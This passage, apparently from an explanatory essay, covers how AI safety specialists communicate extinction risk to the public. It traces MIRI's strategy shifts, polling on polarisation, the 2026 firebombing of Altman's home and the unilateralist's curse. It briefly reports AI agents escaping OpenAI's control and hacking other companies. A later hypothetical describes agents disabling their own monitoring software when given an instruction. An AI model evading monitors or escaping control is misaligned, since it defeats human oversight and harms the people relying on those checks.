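# Speaking about AI risk inside and outside the field: when to address the public and how to convey uncertainty

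## How AI safety specialists talk among themselves and in public

AI safety is research aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. For most of the field's history, its specialists wrote mainly for one another, on web forums, in technical reports and inside a few small organisations. They developed habits of argument, the field's insider norms, that suit readers who share much of their background. Since 2023 they have spoken far more often to legislators, journalists and general audiences, who lack that background and want other things from an expert. These audiences' expectations are the public-facing norms, and a specialist who follows one set of norms closely will often break the other.

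On a specialist forum, the sentence "I think there is a 10% chance AI kills everyone" would be unremarkable. Readers would ask which years the 10% covers, whether it assumes that governments do nothing, and whether "kills everyone" includes a future in which some people survive without control over anything. Quite a few would think the figure too low. On television, the same sentence reaches people who have never met the argument behind it. They hear that AI kills everyone, along with a number that has no visible source, and miss the 90% chance that it doesn't. The presenter, who may have only a minute left, will want to know who measured the 10% and whether people who believe it still save for a pension.

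In October 2026, *Fortune* published Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about extinction from AI for over two decades. The headline mentioned his retirement account and included the phrase "AI kills all humans guy". His estimate, better-than-even odds that humanity has less than ten years left, appeared in the summary. The headline contains nothing false, but someone who reads no further won't learn how likely the catastrophe is or why anyone expects it.

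### Basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some writers define it more strictly. For example, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from MIRI, requires that the system substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Properly, it is a spread of probabilities over dates, though people usually quote a single year. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports a median answer of 9 years and a mean of 14.6, with one outlier at 52. A reporter who asked for "MIRI's timeline"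 that autumn could in good faith have printed either nine years or fifteen.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and its exact meaning varies with the speaker. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, has offered 10% over the next 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments. In April 2024 he put the existential risk at more than 50%, without specifying a period. Bensinger and colleagues present the two statements together. The difference could reflect a change of mind, a longer period or a different audience, and we can't tell which from the figures alone. It can also be unclear whether a p(doom) assumes that superintelligence is built. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but sees only a one-in-three chance of anyone building it within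 20 years, could honestly answer 90% or, leaving aside other routes to catastrophe, 30% for that period.

Three terms describe ways of getting the risk wrong in public. Overstatement is presenting a risk as more likely, nearer or larger than the speaker's evidence supports, and understatement is the opposite. A speaker whose evidence supports a 10% risk does neither by saying so, however alarming the figure sounds. Dismissiveness is the mistake of concluding that a risk deserves no weight because nobody knows whether it is real.

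### How specialists argue among themselves

AI safety specialists habitually state personal probabilities because words hide disagreement. Two researchers may both call the risk "serious" when one means 2% and the other 60%, and stating the numbers lets them argue about the difference. A number also commits the speaker to a claim that later events can count against. However, people outside the field mostly see percentages in weather reports and drug trials, where the figures are based on data. They assume that a specialist's figure for AI risk is too, and when they learn that it is a judgement, some will conclude that the speaker made it up. The habit has nonetheless spread. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI risk in December 2023, he began by asking the invited experts for their "p(doom)", according to Harlan Stewart in MIRI's revived newsletter (2024).

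Specialist posts often begin with an "epistemic status", a line telling the reader how sure the author is and how much work went into the piece. Two examples appear on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for MIRI's 2024 update. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that funds much of AI safety research.) One post there is labelled "Speculation from two decently informed advocates armed with anecdata"; another, on the health costs of childhood stunting, is marked as exploratory. The label lets people publish half-formed ideas without misleading anybody, provided the reader sees it, but it is lost when someone copies only a later passage. In the comments on the same page, one participant said that forum posts reach decision-makers "down the grapevine" surprisingly often, and another replied that this is not a good thing if the information is wrong.

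Specialists also argue at great length. MIRI published one dispute as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argue over whether one AI system could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* was part of another long dispute, about how far anyone should trust Yudkowsky's own risk estimates. Its author later posted a list of changes for a second version, the first of which was to either drop the post's central claim or defend it more explicitly. Specialists respect this kind of revision, since they argue at such length in order to find mistakes. But a legislator's aide with ten minutes to read may conclude that the field agrees on nothing, and would have trouble finding the points on which both sides do agree.

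Specialists have also tended to keep party politics out of the discussion. The classic reason comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Politics Is the Mind-Killer", which argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers and won't give up a bad one that supports their side. For AI risk there was also a practical reason, which is that when a cause belongs to one party, the other party opposes it. But elected officials have to know who else supports a measure and what those supporters will want in return, and a speaker who considers such questions beneath the subject can offer them little help with this.

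### Inferential distance

The best-known account of why explanation fails between specialists and everyone else is *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007). An inferential distance is the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's claim. Yudkowsky argued that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 hunter-gatherers, where everyone shared nearly all background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is or why water is good. In such a band, anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was a liar or a fool, and anyone who failed to see something obvious was stupid or obstinate. Yudkowsky proposed that people still react this way, although a modern science may lie a hundred steps from common knowledge.

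As a result, the explainer goes back one step when the listener needs several, and the listener, seeing no support for the claim, decides that the speaker is crazy. Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. That argument carries a lot of weight with a physicist, but someone who never learned why scientists value simplicity finds it only mildly interesting and sees the biologist's confidence as arrogance. Telling listeners that they lack the background makes things worse because it sounds condescending. The remedy is to start from what the audience already accepts and explain every step from there.

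The 10% sentence skips at least four such steps. Bensinger and colleagues give them in this order: AI progress does not stop at the human level, a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and building such a system would then be lethal. A fifth step is that a person can reasonably assign a probability to an event that has never happened. A forum reader has already accepted all five, or has a settled objection to one of them, before the conversation starts.

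The evolutionary part of Yudkowsky's theory is conjecture, and he offered no experiment to support it, but his advice would stand without it. A more serious problem is that specialists can use the theory to explain away every objection. If they assume that outsiders disbelieve an argument only because they haven't been shown all its steps, they rule out the possibility that an outsider has found a bad step. Some evidence also suggests that specialists overestimate the distance. In early 2023 the public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote in the 2024 update that many non-specialists' first reactions to hearing about AI risk had been reasonable and grounded.

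### What a public audience asks for

A public audience has little time, so the speaker has to be brief. It also hears most statements second-hand, so each claim has to stay accurate when repeated by someone who has forgotten the rest. Both demands are hard to reconcile with specialists' liking for qualification. In MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, planned to address this with a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out.

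The public also needs a reason to believe the speaker. On a forum, at least in principle, an argument counts the same whoever makes it, because readers can check it. Most of the public cannot, so they rely on credentials, institutions and the knowledge that other scientists have reviewed the work. AI safety researchers gave up much of this when they built their own channels. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that publishes on forums such as LessWrong because even the fastest conference takes about three months. In the magazine's words, this lost the field the "inherited legitimacy of academia". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. That is a fair reason unless the researcher will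 later need strangers to listen.

Finally, the audience expects speakers to answer for what they said. Forum users expect this too, but they follow the revisions, while the public remembers the headline. One commenter on MIRI's update worried that if MIRI told everybody that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) is extremely hard, and the next few years then brought real or apparent progress, MIRI would lose the credibility to warn about anything else. Another replied that MIRI should say what it believes regardless, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. The second commenter seems right about what a speaker owes the public, but did not address the first commenter's prediction about how the public would react.

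To meet these demands, the opening sentence might become: "I have worked on AI safety for ten years. I think there is about a one in ten chance that AI smarter than any of us kills everyone in the next twenty years, though some colleagues put it higher and others lower. The companies building it do not yet know how to control it." This version gives a source for the number, a time period, a condition and a first reason. It is also about five times as long, and a headline writer could still reduce it to the original.

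### From early caution to mass attention

Much of the history of public speaking about AI risk concerns MIRI, partly because MIRI has often changed its mind and has published its reasons each time. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it worked mainly on building communities of people who might think well about AI risk, and the 2007 essays were part of that work.

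Its leaders did little in those years to reach the general public. Soares later gave one reason in MIRI's *2018 Update*. In the late 1990s, he wrote, even serious people talked in circles about AI risk, and promoting a muddled idea does little good among scientists, who can tell it is muddled. Others in the field worried that blunt talk would cause panic or would reach the public only as science fiction about robots. That worry was still common in effective altruism circles shortly before 2023.

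The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) changed the first of these conditions by putting the argument into one book that an outsider could read from the beginning. Soares described the progress by saying that a 14-year-old could now pick up a copy and skip the old confusions. In January 2015, around a conference in Puerto Rico, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and this mild wording attracted a broad group of signatories, thousands in all, including many leading AI researchers. The letter's effect on opinion in universities is less clear. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written the subject off as "very fringe".

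The Puerto Rico conference left MIRI feeling free to withdraw from outreach. Soares estimated that by 2018 outreach of one kind or another made up a large majority of the research activity inspired by concern about AGI, and MIRI thought its own staff were better at the core technical work. It therefore made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody made a case for releasing them. In the 2018 update, Soares explained that an insight into alignment might also help others build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which insights would. Researchers who knew this had begun to avoid ideas they might have to publish, and they reported thinking more freely when they worked in private. Writing for wide audiences also took time, and MIRI believed it needed to move quickly. Soares expected the policy to have substantial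 drawbacks: less feedback from outside, and more trouble attracting recruits and donors. Most of MIRI's work no longer had to follow the norms for addressing the public, or to a degree those for addressing other specialists, who could no longer check it. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push the policy protected had "largely failed".

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave the public its own experience of capable AI. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, known as the pause letter. The signatories of the 2015 letter had asked for research, but the new signatories called on all AI laboratories, including those of major companies, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not comply.

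Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. A week later he published an article in *TIME* demanding an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky meant this as a description of what enforcing a treaty involves, but the passage was short and vivid, and it was the part many people repeated. He also posted the article on LessWrong with several clarifying addenda, which *TIME* readers did not see. The article still succeeded by ordinary measures. Stewart reports that it was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House briefing. The heads of leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May, and the Senate forum followed in December.

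In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Bourgon explained in the update that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that the events of 2023 had raised its hope that governments might agree to halt development. Even so, Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us". Under Duleba's strategy, which followed in May, MIRI would address policymakers, their advisers and the general public. It would be blunt, partly because many people at other organisations shared its view in private but published a diluted version. Duleba said that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in mainstream politics without seeming absurd.

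Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research program, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She wrote that MIRI's advantage in the longer run lay in research, and that the debate lacked technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the companies. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would also discourage people from doing technical work.

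The first year went slowly. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe describes many failed attempts to write something both approachable and as exact as MIRI wanted, and a new website that did not launch in 2024 as planned. The staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt but disagreed about the audience. Senior staff knew from long experience what mistakes clever readers like themselves make, while the new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary people. Each group doubted the other's drafts. By spring, Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. For 2025, the team resolved to speak sooner and accept some awkwardness.

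In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In its December appeal for funds, MIRI (2025) counted millions of views for the authors' interviews and reported that several members of Congress had called the book valuable to their thinking. It also wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. The appeal raised about $3.4 million, which was 56% of the target but still MIRI's best result ever, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). When commenters pressed for evidence that the strategy worked, a MIRI employee answered that the organisation's past offered little guide because it meant to try things unlike anything it had done before. MIRI has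 an interest in these figures, which measure attention and goodwill and do not separate the book's effect from that of another year's progress in AI. By June 2026, MIRI had also widened its subject matter with a daily news channel, introduced in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come for the other topics will stay for the coverage of extinction.

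AI risk gained mass attention in September 2026, though MIRI was not the immediate cause. Over the summer, AI agents had escaped OpenAI's control and hacked other companies, according to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). Then the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that the company's head of alignment science agreed. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #81* (2026), an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter, traces the surge in attention to Coxon's post and to the company chief executives who called for a slowdown in the days after it. *TIME* put the subject on its cover with Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026). By the end of the month, world leaders had discussed AI at the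 United Nations and during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #82* (2026).

The warnings now came from people inside the companies, who could point to recent incidents, and this made them easier for an audience to accept. Editors still treated them as disputed claims to be paired with an opposing view. In mid-September 2026, the news site Zeteo published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) and announced an essay for the following day by the technology critic Paris Marx, who doubts the warnings. The editor presented the two as "each side of this contentious issue".

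## Deciding whether to address the public

The AI safety field deliberately excluded the public for years, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Specialists expected to prevent a catastrophe through research and private conversations with executives and officials, and many thought a wider audience would only hinder this work. They worried that their ideas would lose accuracy as they spread, that talk of powerful AI would attract people who wanted to build it, that the subject would become partisan, and that alarm might drive somebody to violence. All four have since happened to some degree. Whether they justify staying quiet depends on how much speaking publicly contributed to them and how much harm silence would have done.

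### Ideas lose accuracy as they spread

Effective altruists call their version of this worry the fidelity model. Kerry Vaughan set it out in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that promotes the movement. Fidelity means how much of an idea is preserved when one person passes it to another. Vaughan thought that people who hear about effective altruism usually get the message but lose its depth and qualifications, because the medium has no room for them. Vaughan judged a medium by how many ideas it can carry, how much depth it allows, how much feedback the speaker gets, and whether people in that setting ever change their minds. A political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long conversation in person does well.

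The main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. The philosopher Will MacAskill had written a 15-page paper on it, but newspapers ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." A reader put off by the headline may be harder to persuade later than one who has heard nothing, so bad coverage can reduce the number of people who ever accept an idea. The Centre therefore became sceptical of mass media.

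The headlines show that coverage distorts ideas, but Vaughan did not count how many readers they repelled or recruited. MacAskill and others expected some distortion but gave the interviews anyway, because newspapers reach far more people than a philosophy journal does. Addressing the public about AI risk has had similarly mixed results. Many people remember Yudkowsky's *TIME* article for its mention of airstrikes, but it also introduced the subject to John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore who had known nothing about AI and now runs a nonprofit that explains the risk to general audiences.

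Some misunderstandings also do more harm than others. Someone who remembers only that "scientists think AI could kill us" has lost the probability and the reasoning but kept the gist. It is worse if people wrongly believe that a specialist called for them to bomb data centres, because they may hold that against the whole field. The fidelity model is therefore more useful for choosing what to say, and where, than for choosing whether to speak. It also assumes that an idea spreads only if its supporters spread it, which has not been true of AI risk since 2023.

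### Talk of powerful AI attracts builders

Transformer reports that specialists also kept quiet because they feared that attention might start a race towards superintelligence. The main evidence supporting this fear is the founding of OpenAI, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped motivate.

Physicists faced the same problem in 1939. Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the reaction, which meant a bomb of unprecedented power might be possible. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, add that Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German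 threat.

In both cases the warning reached people who could build the thing it warned about, and Rotblat did not address the public at all. The argument is therefore strongest against talking to engineers, investors and governments, the people the quiet approach did address. It is also much weaker than it was in 2014. Several companies now compete openly to build superintelligence, and they won't learn from another television interview about extinction that AI might be powerful. The argument still applies to unpublished technical findings. Rotblat's case suggests that even there silence may only delay disclosure, since other physicists were running similar experiments and could have released the same information.

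### Concern about extinction becomes partisan

The polling firm YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A commenter in the 2023 forum thread *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* had guessed that the subject would eventually become a liberal issue, though not inevitably.

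Liberals used to be three points less concerned than conservatives and are now 17 points more concerned, almost entirely because liberal concern rose. Conservatives did not measurably turn against the idea. Their concern fell by one point, which is too small a change to interpret, since two YouGov polls of all adults in 2023 differed by three points (46% were concerned in one and 43% in the other, taken in November). Conservatives may still have reacted against the idea, because their concern might have risen along with everyone else's if the subject had stayed out of party politics.

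Nobody can infer the effect of advocacy from this trend. Specialists spoke out far more between 2023 and 2026, but AI also became much more capable, and a Republican president took office and championed the industry. In the journalist Robert Wright's essay *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026), Casey Newton, who co-hosts a *New York Times* technology podcast, is quoted as saying that to people on the left AI looks like "mostly a right wing elite project". Any of these changes could have alarmed liberals without changing conservatives' level of concern. The escape of OpenAI's agents in summer 2026 can't explain the whole increase, because YouGov had already recorded a rise in overall concern during 2025. The group of people who call themselves liberal also changed between 2023 and 2026. To isolate the effect of advocacy, a researcher would have to compare people who heard a warning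 with similar people who didn't.

Democratic and Republican voters also disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about some of the policies for dealing with it. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, surveyed voters three times in 2025 about a plan to override state AI laws and found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition", according to its report *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026). These surveys predate the YouGov poll, so the agreement may not have lasted. As long as it lasts, a speaker who worries about partisanship can talk about measures that both parties' voters support. Keeping quiet would not help much, because politicians are taking sides on AI anyway.

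### The attack of April 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. According to the authorities, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas who had a jug of kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman, the Associated Press reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

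He pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). As of July, the court had not yet held a preliminary hearing. Claims about his motive rest on the document, his earlier posts and the prosecution's allegations.

The suspect had been in contact with two protest groups. About two years earlier, he had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. He posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) adds that he had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. According to the television station KRDO, the other group, Stop AI, said that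 he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would.

Within days of the attack, officials and industry figures blamed people who warn about extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite", and called the attack the logical outcome of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that spreading such ideas has consequences. San Francisco's district attorney asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) also reports the obvious reply that AI executives have themselves often said the technology could cause disaster. Altman wrote on the day of the attack that fear of AI is justified,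 while asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". A rule against mentioning extinction would therefore apply to the companies as well as their critics.

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, gives a more careful version of the accusation in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Her examples include the Islamic State, the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski, and the Zizians, a cult-like group with roots in the online rationalist community that authorities have linked to six deaths. Because all of these cases involved violence, they can't show how often apocalyptic belief leads to it. In a 2022 poll she cites, nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, and almost none of them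 have attacked anyone, which suggests that such belief very rarely leads to violence. The low rate does not fully absolve the speakers, because a very small effect on each listener can still matter when the audience is tens of millions of people.

Wright separates responsibility for violence from its causes, which the accusers conflated. Speakers are not morally responsible for crimes they neither urged nor intended, and making them legally responsible would threaten free speech. But certain kinds of speech may still make violence more likely, and conscientious speakers should want to know which. Wright sees no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments contributed more to this attack than did the perception that rich and powerful people were keeping those arguments from getting a fair hearing in politics.

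In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks extinction likely, asks people to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if the speaker believes it. He thinks it acceptable to state a probability of extinction, or to say that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone will die, provided the speaker believes it. These claims describe cause and effect rather than assigning blame, and he objects that critics who want people to stop making them never discuss whether they are true. Speakers give up very little by following his distinction, because listeners can understand the whole argument for AI risk without hearing anyone called a murderer.

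Some organisations had already set similar limits. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to direct its public engagement, because of clips in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

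Yudkowsky answered the accusation three days after the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He accepts that this involves force, but argues that a law makes force predictable, so people can avoid it by complying, which they can't do with an individual's attack. A commenter on the post cited a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Reading about nonviolent protest made people more favourable to the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reading about violent protest had no detectable effect. Another commenter replied that such experiments miss how violence works through intimidation, and that journals are reluctant to publish evidence that it succeeds. A speaker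 can still tell an angry audience that the available experiments have not shown that violence helps.

PauseAI and Transformer both argue that public campaigning makes violence less likely, because it gives frightened people something lawful to do. Transformer points to the climate movement, which has spoken of existential stakes for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The April case only partly supports this argument. The suspect had found two peaceful groups, and both had enforced their rules against him, but neither drew him into peaceful politics. Organised groups can at least notice a dangerous person and warn others, which no one could do about a stranger reading alone at home. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that in November 2025 Stop AI alerted the major AI companies that one of its people was missing and might be a danger to himself or others.

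### What silence costs

One argument for going public is that people are entitled to a say in risks that others impose on them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project that three parties could carry out. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. A vote among the three would approve the project, and it seems wrong to count only their votes. Newton said that the average person looks at AI and thinks, "I have no meaningful control over it".

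Evidence can't settle whether people have this right, but it can help show whether they could use it. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he was wary of addressing non-experts about extinction without some confidence that they knew enough to contribute productively. His worry is fair when the question is how to design regulations, but weaker when the question is whether to accept the risk at all. Patients decide whether to accept the risks of surgery without knowing how to operate. Non-experts also can't learn enough to contribute if everyone who has the knowledge stays quiet.

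Another argument is that laws need public support. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that Congress will legislate on AI and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. Polls already show wide support for regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents backed independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026. Yet Wright judged that similar support had produced no meaningful federal regulation by April 2026. PauseAI concludes that public opinion changes policy only when people organise around it.

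Specialists have sometimes limited risky research without appealing to the public. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But those scientists were restraining their own research, whereas most AI safety specialists can restrain the companies that build AI only with the companies' consent or through a law.

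Leicht objects mainly to building a mass movement, so a specialist can accept his argument and still explain the risk in interviews. He expects that a movement would end up campaigning for whatever draws a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, and would drop the issue of extinction. It might also waste what he sees as the field's best assets, the credibility of its experts and the vague public support for regulation. Transformer answers that extinction already came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll, so people worried about it may need allies to get it onto the agenda at all.

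Silence also leaves the subject to the companies, whose executives have been describing catastrophic risks in public for years. If independent specialists keep quiet, the public will still hear about extinction, but mostly from people with a financial interest in what governments do about it. Investors and AI executives also fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million of it, according to Wright. The network backed a bill that would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years. A few specialists giving interviews can't match that spending, and nobody has shown that their interviews reduce its effect, but they can change who explains the danger to the public.

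Finally, many people may share a worry that nobody voices, each thinking they are alone. The first YouGov polls fit this idea, since nearly half of Americans were already concerned about extinction in 2023, when specialists had only begun to address the public. The worry is no longer hidden, but most of those who have it give it little priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

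One explanation for the difference is that people see nothing they can do. Sherman thinks advocates no longer have to persuade people that superintelligence is bad, only "that they can make a difference". A less hopeful explanation is that many of the answers were shallow. Another commenter in the 2023 forum thread warned that people asked about a concept they know nothing about give answers that are easy to sway and don't affect how they vote. The June poll fits both explanations, and it came before the news about the escaped agents and the resignations at AI companies. Either way, the poll is a reason to explain the danger and say what could be done, rather than simply announce it.

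### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people know the same thing, any of them can publish it, and nobody can undo the publication. Until the late 1970s, for example, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and printed it because they thought nuclear secrecy was making the Cold War worse. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the problem that when each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

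Suppose that ten researchers know how a new AI system got around its safety controls, and that publishing the method would in fact do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that disclosure helps, and so a 90% chance of staying silent. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one discloses is therefore

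1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

If N people each have an independent probability p of mistakenly deciding to disclose, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With twenty researchers and a p of 10%, that chance is 88%, even if nobody in the group is reckless or selfish. But colleagues who have read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance. If the researchers always erred together, the chance of disclosure would be only 10%. Real groups fall somewhere in between.

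The curse also works in reverse. Suppose disclosure would help but needs the consent of all ten, as a joint statement does. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A field in which anyone may publish will therefore publish too much, and an organisation in which any reviewer can stop a statement will say too little. Specialists who cite the curse as a reason for caution often mention only the risk of publishing too much.

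A majority vote protects against both mistakes. If the ten researchers vote and disclosure needs six of them, the chance that six or more wrongly favour it is about 1 in 7,000, again assuming independent errors. When no vote is possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how one would go and following the result. A person can also require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of their model, where a typical error is one unit, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate the benefit at more than zero. If four people could each act, each should wait until they estimate it at one unit or more, because if only one of the four wants to publish, the other three have probably noticed something that person missed.

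Following this advice would have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, since most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that outsiders might have voted in favour, and that successful unilateral acts may be better remembered than failed ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view, and observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Ellsberg's case suggests that a vote among insiders is a poor test when those insiders are keeping the public uninformed.

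The unilateralist's curse no longer applies to most public speech about AI risk. The public has already heard that AI might kill everyone, so a specialist who declines to repeat it protects nothing. The curse still applies in full to facts that only a few people know.

### Questions to ask before speaking

A specialist can work through the decision by asking five questions in order. Suppose a university researcher tests AI agents that anyone can buy and finds that several of them will disable the software that monitors them, and that one instruction makes them do it almost every time. A journalist hears about the work and asks her for an interview.

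1. **Is the claim already public?** If it is, repeating it adds little danger, and the remaining questions are mostly about doing it well. People already know that agents sometimes evade controls. They don't know the instruction, so she has two decisions to make rather than one.

2. **Is it the speaker's expertise?** She ran the tests and can say what the agents did and how often. She has no special knowledge of how likely extinction is or what Congress should do. If the journalist asks, she can say that she is answering as a citizen, or suggest someone else.

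3. **Can the speaker retract it?** She can correct a mistaken figure, though the correction will reach fewer people than the original and a false alarm would cost her some credibility. She can't take back the instruction once it is in print, so she needs much stronger reasons to release it.

4. **Who is harmed by silence?** Companies are running these agents now and relying on the monitoring. They need to know that it can fail, and regulators do too. Almost none of them need the instruction itself. The exceptions are the developers, who can't fix the fault without it.

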